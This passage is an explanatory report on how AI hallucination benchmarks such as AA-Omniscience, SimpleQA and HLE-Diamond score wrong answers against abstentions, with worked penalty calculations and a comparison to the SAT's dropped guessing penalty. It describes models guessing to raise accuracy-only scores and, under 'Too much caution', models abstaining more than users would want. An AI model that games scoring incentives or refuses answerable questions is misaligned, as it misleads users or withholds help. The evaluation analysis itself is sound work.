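OpenAI has mostly reported errors separately from accuracy. When it released results for GPT-5, it reported that 4.5 percent of the factual claims in the reasoning version's responses to ChatGPT traffic were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for o3. It also reported the average number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for GPT-5 and 7.7 for o3. Readers could therefore see that GPT-5's lower error rate was not simply the result of much shorter, less informative answers.

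OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August and an October version of the model on SimpleQA. Accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. If both figures are shares of all questions, subtracting one point for each wrong answer lowers the net score from −3 to −8 per 100 questions. OpenAI did not publish a net score, but readers can calculate one with this or any other penalty.

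OpenAI's launch announcements have emphasised successes. The results table for GPT-5.2, released three months after the preprint, opens with success rates on office tasks and on SWE-Bench Pro. In May 2026 the company said, based on internal tests, that its new default model for ChatGPT was much more factual, according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates way less* (2026). The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven main points, on subjects such as cybersecurity and resistance to misuse, but none on factual errors.

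The researchers worked at OpenAI but did not control the company's launch tables. OpenAI would also gain little from being the only developer to lead with a penalised score, for the same reason that the first developer to switch gains little in the dilemma version of the two-developer game. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* concluded that the proposal needed coordination across the industry.

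### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, ten weeks after Kalai and colleagues' preprint, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience without waiting for such coordination. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the preprint on how existing tests encourage guessing, and the test is the clearest case of somebody acting on that argument.

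The firm reports the net score on a scale from −100 to 100. It also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct.

The penalty changed the ranking of the models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. An OpenAI paper inspired the test, but an Anthropic model came first, so it is hard to see the proposal as a way of favouring OpenAI.

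Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the 3,000-question revision of October 2026, now lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent.

| Percentage of questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
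| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Anthropic reported 57 for Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. The two figures use the same formula but are not comparable, because Anthropic used the older public questions and Artificial Analysis mainly uses private ones from the revised set.

### When a guess pays in the Intelligence Index

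AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the Intelligence Index, but the index does not use the net score. Artificial Analysis gives 10 percent to accuracy and 5 percent to one minus the hallucination rate. If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right and *w* the share it gets wrong, the test contributes this many points:

10*a* + 5(1 − *w*/(1 − *a*))

If a model gets 500 of a test's 1,000 questions right, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 250, its hallucination rate is 250 out of the 500 it did not get right, or 50 percent. If it guesses on one more question and is wrong, the rate rises to 251 out of 500, which lowers its index score by 0.01 points. If it is right, it gains 0.01 points for accuracy but loses about 0.005 because the hallucination rate rises slightly, to 250 out of 499. A wrong guess therefore lowers the score by twice as much as a right one raises it, so guessing raises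 the expected score only when the model is more than two-thirds confident.

This threshold depends on how the model did on the rest of the test. The effective penalty is

*L* = (1 − *a*)/(2(1 − *a*)² − *w*)

| Right (percent) | Wrong (percent) | Confidence at which one more guess pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 44 percent |
| 50 | 25 | 67 percent |
| 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 5 | 58 percent |
| 68 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 22 | None |

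The last row is odd because, on these rounded figures, Fable 5.1 would gain nothing by answering a question it was certain about instead of abstaining. The model gets so many questions right that few remain in the denominator of its hallucination rate. Replacing an abstention with a right answer adds 0.01 points for accuracy, but it also shrinks that denominator, and the higher rate subtracts about as much.

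Artificial Analysis could fix this by dividing errors by the total number of questions. With the same weights, the threshold would be one-third for every model. Using the net score instead would make it one-half for every model. Either rule would also be simple enough to state in a prompt, which isn't possible with the current threshold because it depends on the test results.

The present rule favours caution overall. If all 15 percent rewarded accuracy, Fable 5.1 would get 10.2 index points from this test and Gemini 4 Carbon would get 8.8. Under the actual weights, Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 and Carbon 10.3. This shifts the gap between them by more than three points, while the top two models in the index were one point apart when its current version came out.

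### Have established tests changed their rules?

AA-Omniscience penalized wrong answers from the start, so its creators did not have to persuade anyone to give up an older way of scoring it. Kalai and colleagues wanted to change how tests that developers already reported were scored. Of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, only AA-Omniscience scores an abstention above a wrong answer.

Humanity's Last Exam had a good opportunity to start penalising wrong answers when its organisers revised it in 2026 to produce HLE-Diamond, since any revision breaks comparisons with old scores. But Artificial Analysis still scores HLE-Diamond by the share of right answers. The exam also compares models' stated confidence with their results, though Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would have a perfect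 calibration score.

A legal benchmark came closer to penalizing wrong answers. The legal AI company Harvey worked with Artificial Analysis on a new version of its benchmark for legal work, run on 120 private tasks. Graders now check each document against its sources, and a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, such as an invented fact. A model still gains nothing by abstaining, because submitting no document also earns no credit.

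### How large should the penalty be?

Any penalty involves a judgement about how harmful errors are, and that judgement can decide which model wins. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon only when the penalty is below about 0.54. Each developer could defend a penalty that favours its own model.

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty fits every use, because an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. The researchers therefore suggest testing each model at several stated penalties. This would show whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, but it would also produce several scores, and a developer could headline the most favorable one.

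The exact penalty matters less for some decisions than for others. In the SimpleQA experiment, any penalty above about 0.53 points would have made the error-reducing step worthwhile for all four models when the rule was unstated. Two evaluators, one in favor of deducting 1 point per error and the other 3, would both have advised the developers to adopt it.

### Too much caution

Penalties can also push a model to abstain too often. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 4 percent, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. When the model was unsure, a user might have preferred a guess with a warning to no answer.

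Net score limits this problem because a model loses a point for every question it could have answered correctly but didn't. When a hallucination rate is reported alone, a model can reach zero by refusing every question. Net score can still mislead on very hard tests, where most answers are wrong. A model scores higher on those tests by not answering, so one that had learned nothing could finish above one that had learned a little.

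Grading answers as right, wrong or abstained also leaves out hedged answers such as "I think it's 1987, but check", which many people would give. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and would like tests to handle such answers. A grader would then have to decide how much credit to give a hedged answer that is correct and how much to deduct for one that is wrong.

### Users rarely state the stakes

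The researchers acknowledge that a test with an open rubric is less like ordinary use than one without a stated rule, because people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it must be before it answers.

One added instruction raised GPT-5 mini's error rate from 21 to 77 percent. A model that follows instructions this closely could do well at every stated penalty and still guess freely when a user asks a question with no stated penalty. Open rubrics measure whether a model can control its guessing, but evaluators also need to ask questions without a rubric and count the errors to find out what it does by default. Anthropic's net score and AA-Omniscience both report that count.

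### Would separate error rates be enough?

A developer could instead publish its counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let each buyer choose the penalty for wrong answers, as in the chemistry example. OpenAI nearly does this for SimpleQA.

Reporting error rates alongside accuracy is the easier norm to spread, but it puts less pressure on developers. Leaderboards rank models by one number, and a developer that wants to be first will train for that number even if the leaderboard also lists an error rate. Kalai and colleagues wanted to change what developers aim for. In the SimpleQA experiment, a developer that ranked its own candidate models by accuracy would have rejected the step that reduced errors, even if it disclosed its errors carefully.

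Some buyers may also be right to prefer accuracy. A programmer who can test a piece of code in seconds loses little when a model's attempt fails. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it said that models should never make up facts but that failed attempts can be useful when writing new features. Web search also makes many factual answers easier to check, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions have no available answer, and on those a model must still either guess or abstain.

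### How the College Board dropped its penalty

Exams for people have used the same formula. The College Board, the American non-profit that owns the SAT college admission test and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, used to subtract a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with five options. Under that penalty, answering raises a student's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 20 percent, which is the chance of picking the right option at random. The penalty was meant to cancel out luck, so a student who guessed blindly gained nothing on average, but one who could rule out a single option had a 25 percent chance of being right and should have guessed. It was far milder than the net score, which discourages any guess with less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

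The College Board ended the penalty for wrong answers on AP exams in 2011 and on the SAT in 2016, when it redesigned the test. Kalai and colleagues recommend the opposite change for AI tests, and the two positions are compatible because the tests serve different purposes. An exam is meant to measure what a student knows, and a wrong answer on it misleads nobody. A penalty also puts timid students at a disadvantage against bold ones who know the same amount. When a chatbot guesses, somebody may act on the answer, so a buyer also needs to know how readily it guesses.

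The College Board could make the change on its own. It wrote the questions, marked the papers and issued the only official scores, so every student came under the new rule on the same day and none could choose to report a score under the old one. When the College Board dropped the penalty, the SAT's main competitor, the ACT, already had none.

No organisation controls how everyone scores an AI test and reports the results. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI could add a penalty to Humanity's Last Exam, but developers could keep announcing the percentage of questions their models got right. Artificial Analysis could state a penalty in every HLE-Diamond question in its next revision, but that would change only its own ranking.
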